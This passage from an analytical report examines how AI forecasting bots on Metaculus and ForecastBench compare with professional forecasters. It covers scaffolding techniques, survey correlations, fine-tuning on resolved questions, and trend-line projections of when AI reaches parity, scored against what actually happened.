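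GreeneiBot2, which won that tournament, does far more research before forecasting. According to its maker's description, relayed by Metaculus, the bot queries the news service AskNews, the search engine Perplexity and a GPT-5 web search in parallel. Another tool opens the links in the resolution criteria, takes screenshots and has a model read them. On the OpenAI question, this tool could let the bot check the SEC's website instead of relying on a news article. The bot then forecasts several times, checks that the results meet Metaculus's rules and combines them. Metaculus does not claim that any part of this design made the bot win. Cassi AI, whose bot came sixth, also combines several models' forecasts in the system that led ForecastBench in August.

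Other developers add further steps. The table puts the common ones in order and follows the OpenAI question through them, with invented numbers.

| Step | What happens | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions | The bot asks whether OpenAI has hired banks, and whether a confidential draft counts | – |
| Searches | It looks for answers, then searches again for whatever is missing | – |
| Base rate | It finds that 4 of 50 similar companies filed this soon after the first press reports | 8% |
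| Repeated forecasts | Different models make five forecasts | 3%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 20% |
| Aggregation | The bot takes the median | 6% |
| Recalibration | A formula fitted to old questions corrects for excess caution | 1.6% |
| Cap | The bot never goes below 2% | 2% |

The last two steps together move the forecast from 6% to 2%. Because OpenAI missed the deadline, the change would have raised the score by about 4 points, but it would have lowered the score by 110 if the company had filed in time. The change raises the score on average only if the true chance is below about 3.7%, so a developer needs good evidence that the bot's 6% forecasts are usually too high.

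### The choice of model

Until mid-2025, the model mattered more than anything developers built around it. In the first four tournaments, house bots using a single 30-line prompt came 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and o3 respectively. If elaborate scaffolds had helped much, more of the bots that used them would have beaten the house bots.

Metaculus (2026) concludes from two experiments, in which software searched for better prompts, that better wording could not make up for a weaker model. With one of these prompts, tuned to bring it closer to the Community Prediction, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.8 points a question in autumn 2025, compared with 4.7 with the ordinary prompt. In spring 2026, however, GPT-4.1 with an optimised prompt came seventh among the 65 house bots, slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 on its standard setting, though the difference was well within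 the margin of error.

Letting a model reason for longer seems to improve its forecasts. In spring, Metaculus ran eight models on both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better on the higher one. If the setting made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256. The real chance is higher because all the models answered the same questions.

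By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus's survey were using a frontier model (one of the most capable available). With most competitors using similar models, Metaculus found that the scaffold made a much larger difference than before.

### Where the nine months come from

Metaculus's figure of nine months comes from the 5 to 11 points a question by which the five best scaffolded bots beat a house bot on the same model in autumn 2025. Dividing by the models' monthly gain gives

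5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 months

11 / 0.9 ≈ 12.2 months

The middle of the range, 8 points, comes to about nine months.

The true advantage is probably somewhat smaller, because these five bots were the top finishers in a field of 134 and very likely had some good luck. If all 134 had been equally good, and scores had been about as noisy as in spring 2026, the top five would still have finished about four points above the average by chance. The bots did differ in skill, so less than four points of the advantage is due to luck.

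The estimate also describes the best scaffolds, and a worse one can make a bot less accurate. In Metaculus' collection of advice from bot makers, one developer reports coming 20th in autumn with a fairly simple bot. For spring, the developer added more searches, a formula to make forecasts more extreme, blending with the Community Prediction, and a rule against forecasting without enough research, and the bot dropped to about 63rd. Another developer added an expensive model that used up the day's budget in about four questions, after which the bot submitted 50% for everything.

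The best single-prompt bot dropped out of the top ten in autumn 2025, when it placed 14th of 134. In spring 2026 the best one placed 18th of 173, which is the same result relative to the size of the field, just outside the top tenth. Spring was also the first tournament in which no house bot reached the top ten, but this doesn't show that the scaffolds' lead is growing, because the house bot that placed 10th in autumn was a modified version that could choose its own follow-up searches.

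Newer models also explain part of the spring lead. Most of the top developers ended up using GPT-5.4, while the best house bot ran GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.4 was four months more advanced, that alone would add 3.6 points at the usual rate of improvement.

The rankings are therefore consistent with a lead from scaffolding that opened up in the second half of 2025 and has stayed about the same size. If so, the best bots are above the house bots' trend line but are not improving faster than the house bots. Rankings are a crude measure of this because they don't show how far apart the bots' scores are.

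### Research

Some of the best evidence for any part of the scaffold is for research. According to Metaculus, tests of the AIA Forecaster found that a model does better if it can choose each search after reading the results of the last one than if it gets a single batch of results. In a live test, the system's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without any search. Multiplying its live score of 0.10 by 3.6 gives 0.36, which is much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A system can score that badly only by being confident and wrong, for example because it lacks information about events since its training ended.

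Which search service a bot uses seems to matter little. Over three seasons, Metaculus found that no service had a significant or consistent advantage. In spring 2026 it ran eleven house bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. The bot using Perplexity averaged 3.5 points and the one using AskNews averaged 3.2. Even the bot with no research was not clearly worse than the AskNews bot, since their confidence intervals overlapped. This seems to conflict with the AIA Forecaster result, but some of the intervals were very wide (Perplexity's ran from −2 to 9), so the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference.

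Many developers say that research now limits their bots more than reasoning does. One wrote that a lot of the bot's mistakes came from not having the latest value of the number it was forecasting, or from underestimating how much that number could vary. De Neufville notes that bots also can't always read web pages that people can, especially those that rely on JavaScript, and he expects bots to improve once they can.

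Some companies are looking for information that their rivals don't have. The Hindustan Times reports that Mantic gives its bot specialised paywalled datasets, and that Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past predictions to decide which pundits its bot should use.

### Pooling and debate

As with human teams, pooling helps only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose that a bot averages n forecasts that are equally accurate on their own, and that the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ. The variance of the average's error, as a share of the variance for a single forecast, is

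ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If five runs of one model have errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging them removes only 8% of the error variance. Averaging five different models with a correlation of 0.5 removes 40%. Even with thousands of forecasts, about 90% of the variance would remain in the first case and 50% in the second.

The best open-source bot in spring 2026, nostreambot, includes xAI's Grok alongside other companies' models because its developer found that Grok's errors were less similar to the other models'. The best bots could probably still gain from pooling forecasts. Small teams of them scored about 2.5 points better against the Pros than the top bot did alone, although that difference could be noise.

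It is less clear whether having models discuss a question improves their forecasts. The AIA Forecaster uses a supervising model to reconcile the forecasts of several others, and the reconciled forecast beat a single forecaster in two backtests. But a plain average usually beats a single forecaster too, so the result doesn't show that the discussion helped. One spring bot maker called debate powerful. Another found that having Claude Opus combine the forecasts was no more reliable than taking the median. A third began with 13 roles, including a proponent, an opponent and several analysts, but ended up with a fixed 70/30 blend of two models because the extra roles raised costs without improving accuracy much.

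Discussion also can't fix a mistake that every model makes. One developer described a bot whose supposedly independent forecasters all made the same wrong assumption about the resolution criteria.

### Recalibration and caps

When a bot's forecasts are off in a regular way, its developer can correct them with Platt scaling, which turns each forecast p into a new forecast q by the formula

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

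The developer chooses the values of a and b that would have given the best scores on resolved questions. The formula pushes forecasts away from 50% if b is greater than 1, which helps when a bot's forecasts are too close to 50%, and pulls them towards 50% if b is less than 1. A negative a lowers every forecast, which helps when a bot's forecasts are generally too high. In the OpenAI example, b = 1.5 and a = 0 turn 6% into 1.6%.

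Metaculus found that this improved the Brier score of bot forecasts from the first half of 2025 by an average of 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus calls these gains small, but a forecaster would have to be almost 13 percentage points off on every question to worsen their score by 0.016.

The right correction depends on the model. A formula that corrects a cautious model by making its forecasts more extreme will make an overconfident model worse. One developer blamed a poor spring season on switching halfway through to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident. Several other developers tried making their forecasts more extreme that season but gave up. In the spring survey, bots that made their forecasts more extreme tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30), though this could be chance.

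Recalibration also can't supply knowledge that the bot lacks. In late 2024, pgodzinai was already well calibrated and still lost to the Pros.

A cap on extreme forecasts protects against rare, large losses. If a bot raises a forecast from 0.1% to 2%, it loses about 2 points when the event doesn't happen and gains 300 when it does. The cap therefore improves the bot's average score if such forecasts are wrong more than about once in 160 times. Bots have often been less reliable than that because of simple misunderstandings, such as taking an open question for one that has already resolved. One developer lost 90 points by not telling the bot to assume that the event hadn't happened yet.

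### The bot-maker surveys

Metaculus asked bot makers how their bots worked after the autumn 2025 and spring 2026 seasons, the latest with published survey results, and compared the answers with the bots' scores. Several features that looked important in autumn 2025 had little or no relationship with performance in spring 2026. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

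| Feature | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Caps on extreme forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Explicit base rates | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Testing against the Community Prediction | −0.32 (prize winners only) | +0.17 |
| Development time | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The seasons are not fully comparable, because the spring figures include bots that won no prize. But the autumn evidence for caps was already weak. About seven of the top 15 prize winners used them, compared with four of the other 14.

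The pattern is similar for the number of calls a bot makes to a model. In autumn, prize winners averaged about 28 calls per question and the others 7. But in spring, the correlation between calls and score was only +0.20.

Metaculus tested 33 features in spring, and none was statistically significant after it corrected for the number of tests. The strongest correlation was 0.42, for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast, with a p-value of 0.007. With 33 independent tests and no real effects, at least one p-value that low would occur about one time in five.

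Even a solid correlation would not show that a feature improves forecasts. A developer who can afford 28 calls per question may also have more time and better models. Metaculus points out that a useful technique can look useless if most people implement it badly. Prize winners had to answer the survey to receive their money, so the respondents were unusually successful, and their answers are weak evidence about the average bot.

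Bots that looked up similar questions tended to do better in both seasons. About ten of the 29 prize winners in the autumn survey checked similar questions that had already resolved, and none of the ten non-winners did. In spring, checking similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets correlated with the score at +0.34. Part of that correlation may come from bots using the judgment of the people who forecast or traded on those questions, as with the market prices on ForecastBench.

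### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast. The model forecasts past questions, a program scores its forecasts against the outcomes, and training makes the kind of reasoning that scored well more likely. Mantic did this to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (one that anyone can download and modify), using a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines.

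In a backtest on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, the training raised the model's Baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Gemini 3 Pro. If the questions were binary, that gain equals about 5 head-to-head points, or five to six months of model progress. The best combination in Mantic's experiments included the trained model, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model helped partly because its errors differed from those of the other three. But Mantic had not used that combination in live forecasting, so the training may not have contributed to its tournament results.

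Another company, Lightning Rod, trained a model called Foresight-32B in a similar way. On Metaculus questions kept out of its training, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, a general model about seven times its size. Foresight-32B later came first in the sports section of Prophet Arena, a live benchmark.

So far, this kind of training has helped cheaper open models catch up with the leading closed ones, but it has not produced a model that is clearly better than all of them. Outside developers would need the cooperation of a company such as OpenAI or Google to try it on a leading closed model. Nobody has published such a test, so it is unknown whether the gain would be as large for a model that already forecasts well.

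### Which gains can happen again

Some improvements can be made only once. The developer of nostreambot traced 80 lost points to a mix-up of units on one question and about 150 to ten missed questions. In a tournament of about 350 questions, like that of autumn 2025, fixing both bugs would add two thirds of a point per question, equal to about three weeks of model progress. Recalibration also stops helping once a bot is perfectly calibrated, and pooling can't remove errors that the models share.

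Other gains can recur. Each new model can improve a bot's forecasts, and developers can again train the new model on resolved questions if the model's owner allows it. The bots' research can also keep improving as models get better at running their own searches and developers find new sources of data.

New models may also make some scaffolding unnecessary. One spring bot maker thought the gains from better prompts were shrinking quickly because models now did well without them. Another got good results from a standard Claude agent with a set of tools and little else. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Metaculus had estimated nine months in May, but both figures are too rough to show that the lead is shrinking. If general models come to do what scaffolds do now, they will improve faster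 than the best bots for a while, so their trend would overstate the best bots' progress.

The bot team gained almost 19 points in nine months from mid-2025, and model progress leaves 10 of those points unexplained. Scaffolding could account for most of the 10, since good scaffolds were worth 5 to 11 points in autumn 2025. This estimate is rough, because the 2025 team already included some scaffolded bots and the team's gain has a standard error of almost 5 points. If scaffolding does explain most of the 10 points, the gain was partly a one-time catch-up, and further progress is likely to be closer to the pace of the models themselves.

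## The trend line, the dates it gives and how earlier dates turned out

If part of the bots' catch-up in 2025 was a one-time gain, their future progress depends mostly on how fast the underlying models improve. Metaculus estimates that models using its simple prompt improve by 0.9 points a month and will match the Pros around June 2027. Other forecasts of when AI would catch up with top humans go back to 2024, and some can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's projections for ForecastBench were within about four months of the actual date, if a statistical tie counts as parity. Other extrapolations missed by a year or more, and most survey respondents gave dates that now look too late.

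### How Metaculus draws the line

The trend line comes from a chart that plots each leaderboard model's skill score against its release date. The skill score is set so that GPT-4o scores zero. Metaculus fits the line only to "frontier models", the ones that raised the best score.

Only models that set a record affect the trend line, and the scores that Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* listed in June 2026 show which models those are. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 and set a record of 14.5 on its high reasoning setting. GPT-5 followed in August with 13.7, so it has no effect on the line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly beat the record in late September with 14.9, and three more models broke it within two weeks in November: GPT-5.1 (16.1), Gemini 3 Pro (18.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (19.5). GPT-5.2 came out in December but scored only 13.4.

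The record hardly moved for more than five months and then rose by 4.6 points in eight weeks. Because the steps are so uneven, the slope depends a lot on where you start and stop measuring. The table shows when a model would match the Pros' score of 36.0 at different slopes, each starting from Claude Opus 4.5.

| How the slope is measured | Points a month | Level with the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) to o3 (April 2025) | 1.3 | December 2026 |
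| GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 1.1 | March 2027 |
| Metaculus's fitted line | 0.9 | June 2027 |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.7 | November 2027 |

Using only record-setters makes sense if the question is when the best AI will match the best humans, but it favours models that got lucky. Suppose Metaculus tested 20 equally good models and each score had a standard error of two points, which is roughly the error from one season's questions. The best of the 20 would score about 3.7 points above its true level by chance. If the models came out over 18 months, the record would appear to rise by 0.2 points a month without any progress. The real effect must be smaller, because the models differ in skill and most of their scores are based on more than one season.

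### From a 16-point gap to June 2027

The projection divides the gap between the Pros and the best listed model by the monthly gain:

(36.0 − 19.5) / 0.9 ≈ 18 months

The chart uses release dates, so the 18 months start when the best listed model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out on November 24, 2025. They end at about the start of June 2027. Counting from the date of the leaderboard, June 17, 2026, would give December 2027, which is almost seven months too late.

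For the same reason, June 2027 is the expected release date of a model that can match the Pros, and its score will appear later. Bot makers were using GPT-5.4 by mid-April 2026, but it was still missing from the leaderboard two months later, so a model released in June 2027 might not appear there until the autumn.

When it launched the benchmark in February, Metaculus (2026) predicted that models would pass the Community Prediction by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. These dates allow a rough check on the slope of 0.9 points a month. The two human scores are 13.6 points apart on the June leaderboard, so models would have to gain 0.97 points a month to cover that distance in the 14 months from April 2026 to June 2027. The two rates are close, given that the dates are rounded and the human scores may have moved since February.

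Metaculus calls its June 2027 date a naive extrapolation and gives no range for it. An error of two points in the score of either the Pros or the best model would move the date by about two months, even if the slope were exactly right.

### Adding nine months for scaffolds

In early July 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, adapted the projection to bots with good scaffolds. He extended Metaculus's line to July and added nine months of progress, Metaculus's estimate of the gain from a good scaffold. This put the best bots at around 31, compared with 36 for the Pros. The five-point gap would close in five to six months at 0.9 points a month, so he expected parity around January 2027.

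Metaculus's own figures give a higher number. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.5, and a little over seven months of progress brings the trend line to about 26 in early July. Counting the scaffold as nine months of progress adds another 8 points, for a total of 34. The remaining two points take two months, so the best bots would match the Pros in September 2026. Subtracting nine months from June 2027 gives the same date.

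Alexander's total of 31 implies that models on the simple prompt scored about 23 in July. Starting from 23, they would reach the Pros' level in September 2027 instead of June. He took the starting value from the chart but doesn't say what it was, only the total after adding nine months of progress, so it isn't clear where the three-point difference comes from. The fitted line may run below Claude Opus 4.5's score, which would explain the difference, since a trend line passes through the middle of its points.

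The uncertainty about scaffolds matters more than this disagreement. Nine months is the middle of a range, because the best scaffolds added 5 to 11 points in autumn 2025. Adding 5 points to 26 gives Alexander's 31 and a date around the end of 2026. Adding 11 gives 37, in which case the best bots would already have passed the Pros by about the end of May 2026. Alexander points out that the nine-month estimate was about nine months old, and that several people in the field thought it was too low.

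His August follow-up on Astral Codex Ten gave rounder, approximate scores of 20 for the best ordinary model, 30 for the best scaffolded system and 35 for professional forecasters. The gap between the last two was still five points, which at the same rate would close in early 2027.

Alexander also wrote in July that the trend would put bots "well beyond the best human forecasters" by the following July. Another 12 months of the trend would add 10.8 points and bring the bots to between 42 and 45, a clear lead of 6 to 9 points over the Pros. On a question where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, the bots would give it 74% to 77%.

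But in the August essay he puts the world's best forecasting team, under optimal conditions, above the Pros, at somewhere between 40 and 50. The bots of July 2027 would be about level with that team if it scores in the lower half of that range, but still behind if it scores 50. At 0.9 points a month, they would reach 50 between December 2027 and April 2028. So if the trend continues, the claim that bots will be well beyond the best humans within a year holds for the Pros, but not necessarily for the strongest team.

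### What the matches against the Pros would have predicted

The figure of 0.9 points a month comes from models given the simple prompt, so the matches between the bot team and the Pro team are a separate test of it.

A forecast based on the matches alone would have been far off. Over the first four seasons, the bot team's scores fell from −11.3 to −20.03. A straight line through the four scores drops by 3.5 points a quarter and would have put the bots about 30 points behind the Pros in spring 2026. Metaculus reported that they were actually 1.25 points behind.

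The trend in the models predicts the spring tournament's score much better. The first four seasons averaged −14.5, and their midpoint was the start of 2025. The spring tournament's midpoint was almost 14 months later, by which time the models should have gained about 12.5 points. This gives a predicted score of −2.0, close to the actual −1.25.

The match is too close to be entirely due to the method. The average of the first four seasons could easily be off by five points either way, and the bots didn't improve during those seasons even though the models did. But the calculation affects how to read the 19-point gain since mid-2025. About 10 of those points seemed to need an explanation other than better models. That gain, however, is measured from the bots' worst season. If it is measured from the four-season average, better models could account for almost all of it.

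Extending the trend from the spring result puts the bot team level with the Pro team in April 2026, and the best single bot, which was 4.5 points behind the Pro team, level in late July. These dates are closer to the September date from Metaculus's figures than to Alexander's January 2027, but the spring scores are too imprecise to distinguish between dates a few months apart. On the same trend, the bot team should have led by about 2.4 points in the summer season. It trailed by 0.26 points, but that result is too imprecise to count against the trend.

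People therefore disagree about dates partly because they mean different AI systems. If each system gains the same amount per month, a pooled team of the best bots would reach the Pros' level in spring 2026, the best single bot in the second half of 2026 or around the start of 2027, and a model given a simple prompt in mid-2027.

### The ForecastBench dates

The Forecasting Research Institute published its first projection in October 2025. GPT-4.5, then the best model on ForecastBench, had a Brier score 0.020 worse than the superforecasters' score. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. They projected that the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

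Closing the gap of 0.020 at 0.016 a year would take 15 months. Counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 gives May 2026, half a year before the published date. The dates probably differ because GPT-4.5 was better than the trend, so the gap was smaller for the model than for the fitted line. Both dates come from the same data, and neither method is obviously wrong.

Bastani and colleagues also projected parity separately for the two halves of the benchmark, in June 2026 on dataset questions and in March 2026 on market questions. Both dates can come before the overall one because overall parity requires a single model to do well on both halves, and different models were ahead on each, o3 on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions.

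The market projection was the weakest of the three. Its interval ran from March 2025, seven months before publication, to December 2028. The trend also came from models that were given the market price, several of which mostly copied it. Without the price, the models' scores on these questions improved by 0.036 a year instead of 0.015, though from a much worse starting point.

In January 2026, the institute moved its overall date forward by a month, to October 2026, and its date for dataset questions to May 2026.

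All of these projections describe models with basic prompts and no access to news, but the systems that tied with the superforecasters in July 2026 weren't held to those limits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the leading one, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, filters what it finds and combines the forecasts of several models. ForecastBench only began accepting such outside systems in October 2025. If scaffolds like Cassi AI's improve forecasts as much on ForecastBench as on Metaculus, they could explain why parity came a few months before the projected date, even if the models themselves had improved no faster than expected.

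ForecastBench's models had less help than Metaculus's house bots, yet the institute's expected date for parity was seven months earlier than Metaculus's. The two benchmarks use different questions, and only ForecastBench compares AI with human forecasts from 2024.

### Dates that came from less data

The original ForecastBench paper, by Karger and colleagues in 2024, extrapolated from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, the paper estimated that models could match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 95% interval ran from 9.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.65 × 10²⁸, with the top almost 900 times the bottom.

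The paper's estimate can be turned into a date. According to *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, the model with the most training compute at the time of writing was xAI's Grok 3, with 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the compute behind the largest models was growing 4.9-fold a year. Grok 3 came out in February 2025. At that growth rate, the largest model would pass the threshold in about

ln(6.5 / 4.6) / ln(4.9) ≈ 0.22 years

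or less than three months, which means May 2025. The interval becomes early 2024 to mid-2028, and so begins before the paper came out. The central date was too early. In October 2025, the best model was still clearly behind the superforecasters, and it was GPT-4.5, not whichever model had used the most compute by then.

*Forecasting AI Forecasting* also fitted trends to ForecastBench scores as of June 2025. The fits used only three record-setting models and gave two dates for parity, December 19, 2028 and May 5, 2034. With so few points, one model's score can move the result by years, so giving a date to the day makes little sense.

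On a podcast in 2025, the election forecaster Nate Silver judged that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In October of that year, Bastani and colleagues concluded that Cowen's estimate was closer. Alexander writes that people who forecast by extending trend lines had long expected AI to beat the best humans in 2026 or 2027.

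The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave later dates. In results published on February 23, 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the institute's description of the superforecasters as the most "bullish" group. It points to respondents who thought AI would win early for reasons that had little to do with forecasting skill. For example, many of the questions were about sports, weather and financial data, where quick access to statistics matters more than judgment. One respondent noted that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the humans' score by luck.

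Another superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI because it would take excellent calibration and the restraint to know when not to be confident. That is a reason to expect a later date. So the respondents disagreed about the benchmark as well as about AI, and their median of 2028 doesn't show how much each consideration mattered.

### Scoring the predictions

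Scoring these predictions requires deciding what counts as parity. The institute's July announcement claimed only a statistical tie, which is a low bar because a tie is easy to reach on a noisy test.

A better test would be whether the best estimate of the AI's accuracy is at least as good as the humans'. AI systems met that test on ForecastBench's dataset questions in May 2026, according to the institute. On market questions, Cassi's system moved ahead of the humans at the end of June. On the two combined, it was statistically tied with them in July, but the institute did not claim that it was ahead.

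Good Judgment doesn't accept the July result as parity, because the superforecasters' scores date from 2024. If a new round showed that superforecasters had improved by 0.01 in Brier score since then, AI systems would need another seven or eight months to catch up at the institute's rate of 0.016 a year. The table uses the 2024 superforecaster scores to check the ForecastBench predictions, as the projections did, and counts the statistical tie in July as overall parity.

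| When and who | Prediction | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Karger and colleagues | ForecastBench parity at a level of compute due around May 2025 | Tie in July 2026 | 14 months too early |
| Early 2025, Metaculus Pros | 0.7% chance that a Metaculus bot makes the top 100 of a cup | It did | Much too low |
| 2025, *Forecasting AI Forecasting* | ForecastBench parity in December 2028 or May 2034 | Tie in July 2026 | About 2½ or 8 years too late |
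| 2025, Silver | AI matches top forecasters in 10 to 15 years | Close to parity within about a year | Probably far too late |
| 2025, Cowen | The same in 1 to 2 years | Close to parity within about a year | About right |
| October 2025, Bastani and colleagues | Overall parity in November 2026 | Tie in July 2026 | 4 months too late |
| October 2025, Bastani and colleagues | Parity on dataset questions in June 2026 | May 2026 | 1 month too late |
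| October 2025, Bastani and colleagues | Parity on market questions in March 2026 | End of June 2026 | 3 months too early |
| January 2026, the institute | Overall parity in October 2026 | Tie in July 2026 | 3 months too late |
| January 2026, the institute | Parity on dataset questions in May 2026 | May 2026 | None |
| February 2026, Metaculus | Models pass the Community Prediction by April 2026 | Best listed model 2.8 points short in June | Undecided |
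| February 2026, Metaculus | Models pass the Pros by mid-2027 | – | Still open |
| February 2026, the institute's panel | AI beats superforecasters in 2028, 2030 or 2033 | Tie in July 2026, no clear win | Probably too late |
| July 2026, Astral Codex Ten | Best scaffolded bots match the Pros around January 2027 | Pros took the top four places that summer | Still open |
| July 2026, Metaculus forecasters | 15% chance that a bot wins the summer Metaculus Cup | A bot won | Too low |
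| July 2026, Metaculus forecasters | 95% chance that a bot wins a Cup before 2030 | A bot won in 2026 | None |

The institute's method has the best record so far. The institute measured accuracy directly, used more models than the earlier attempts and predicted only about a year ahead. Its errors were small, with some dates too early and others too late. But all five dates come from the same benchmark and largely the same models, so they are not five independent successes. The market date also came from models that were copying prices, so its small error may have been luck. And the institute predicted progress in models with basic prompts, while scaffolded systems produced the result, so two errors may have partly cancelled out.

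Extrapolating from compute gave a date that was too early, and the trends with only three points gave dates that were much too late. The compute estimate's interval included July 2026, so it was not strictly wrong, but an interval of more than four years is of little use for planning.

Most of the institute's panel expected slower progress than its trend implied. The superforecasters gave the earliest median of the three groups, so they probably came closest. Their question was also harder than the one the institute had extrapolated, because it was about beating a score rather than matching it. If no system has a clear lead until 2028, the superforecasters will have been right, and the tie in July 2026 will have been a poor guide to when AI would win.

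Forecasts of how bots would do in tournaments have been too low several times. The table shows two cases, and forecasters also underestimated Mantic's bot in both the summer and autumn Cups of 2025. These cases are not a fair sample, because Metaculus lists the 0.7% forecast among the bots' biggest wins over the Pros, and bots that do better than expected get more attention than bots that do worse.

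The Pros' mistake in early 2025 is still informative because they explained their reasoning. One of them cited the low rankings of two Metaculus bots and wrote, "I think they'll continue to be there." Assuming that things will stay as they are is usually good forecasting practice, but a probability of 0.7% implies only one such surprise in about 140 cases, which is very confident for a tournament still under way.

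The 15% for the summer 2026 Cup is harder to fault. Events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, so a single win doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The forecasters' log loss was 1.90, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. At one point during the Cup, bots held half of the top ten places. If the forecast was 15% at that time, it was too low given the information available.

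Metaculus's own line gave a date of April 2026, but it has not yet had a proper test, because it goes by release dates and the newest models out by April did not have scores yet. The best model on the June leaderboard was 2.8 points below the Community Prediction. If one of the unscored models turns out to have scored above 22.4, the projection was right. If none of them beat Claude Opus 4.5, its record will have stood for almost five months, and the average gain since GPT-4o will have dropped from 1.1 points a month to 0.85. Models on the simple prompt would then reach the Pros around December 2027, compared with March 2027 by the same first-to-last calculation in June.

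## Whether the rate of improvement will last

After extending the trend by a year, Astral Codex Ten asks, "Do we believe the trendline?" The line rises by 0.9 points a month for models that use Metaculus's simple prompt. It supports the conclusion that bots will soon be well past the best humans only if four things are true:

1. Metaculus has measured the past rate accurately enough to extend it.
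2. Whatever produced the past gains will keep producing them.
3. Human forecasters will stay about as good as they are now.
4. Gains in the models will carry over to the best bots.

### How well the data pin down the past rate

Metaculus fits its line to record-setting models, but the June 2026 leaderboard shows only six of them, counting GPT-4o. An ordinary least-squares line through the six rises by 0.94 points a month, very close to Metaculus's figure, but the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.6 to 1.3. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the six scores as independent, although three of the models came out within two weeks of one another in November 2025. It also leaves out models such as o1, which probably held the record for a while before o3 but score too low to appear in the top 20.

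The table shows how the dates change if the monthly gain is 0.6 or 1.2 points instead of 0.9. The estimates start from Claude Opus 4.5 and assume that a good scaffold adds 8 points, the middle of Metaculus's range.

| Points a month | Model on the simple prompt level with the Pros | Best scaffolded bot level with the Pros | Best scaffolded bot 10 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | March 2028 | January 2027 | June 2028 |
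| 0.9 | June 2027 | September 2026 | August 2027 |
| 1.2 | January 2027 | June 2026 | March 2027 |

If the true rate of improvement is 0.3 points lower than Metaculus's figure, models on the simple prompt will catch up nine months later, but if it is 0.3 points higher, they will catch up less than five months earlier.

Much of the slope also depends on GPT-4o, the only one of the six models from 2024. A line through the other five rises by 0.5 points a month and reaches the Pros' score around January 2029. The six scores also don't show that the trend is straight. A curve that climbs quickly at first and levels off at about 25 points, 11 below the Pros, fits them somewhat better than the straight line. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the better fit is mostly due to o3, which scored well for its date, and adding the missing models from 2024 could change the result.

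Some record-setters were probably lucky too. Claude Opus 4.5 tops the leaderboard, but neither of the bots running it made the top 12 when Metaculus ranked its 65 house bots against one another on the spring 2026 questions. In that ranking, o3 averaged 8.5 points and GPT-5.2 High, released eight months later, averaged 8.6. At the trend's rate of 0.9 points a month, GPT-5.2 High should have scored about 7 points more than o3. GPT-5.2 never set a record, so the trend line doesn't strictly apply to it. But even the winner, GPT-5.1 High, led o3 by only 3 points, about half of what the trend implies for the seven months between them. Each of these scores has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so the trend could still be right.

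ForecastBench provides some independent support for steady progress, since it uses different questions and a different scoring rule. Adjusted Brier scores fell from 0.131 for GPT-4, from March 2023, to 0.101 for GPT-4.5, from February 2025. But even with that much larger set of questions, Bastani and colleagues' 95% interval for the date of parity was two years wide.

In matches against the Pros, the bot team made no clear progress for four seasons, then gained a lot, then hardly improved. The intervals are wide enough to allow for a steady gain of 0.9 points a month, but the scores fit a single jump in late 2025 equally well.

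Models have therefore clearly been getting better at forecasting. The rate of improvement could easily be a third higher or lower than 0.9, so the best bots might be far ahead of the Pros in early 2027 or not until mid-2028.

### Whether models kept improving in 2026

The Hindustan Times credits much of the bots' improvement to a few companies that spend huge sums on scaling up language models. If that is right, the bots' forecasts should keep improving as long as the models do.

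The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The Aggregate Digest (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol led in July 2026 with 161.6. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 or 15 a year that Epoch has measured since 2024. By this measure, general progress did not slow in 2026.

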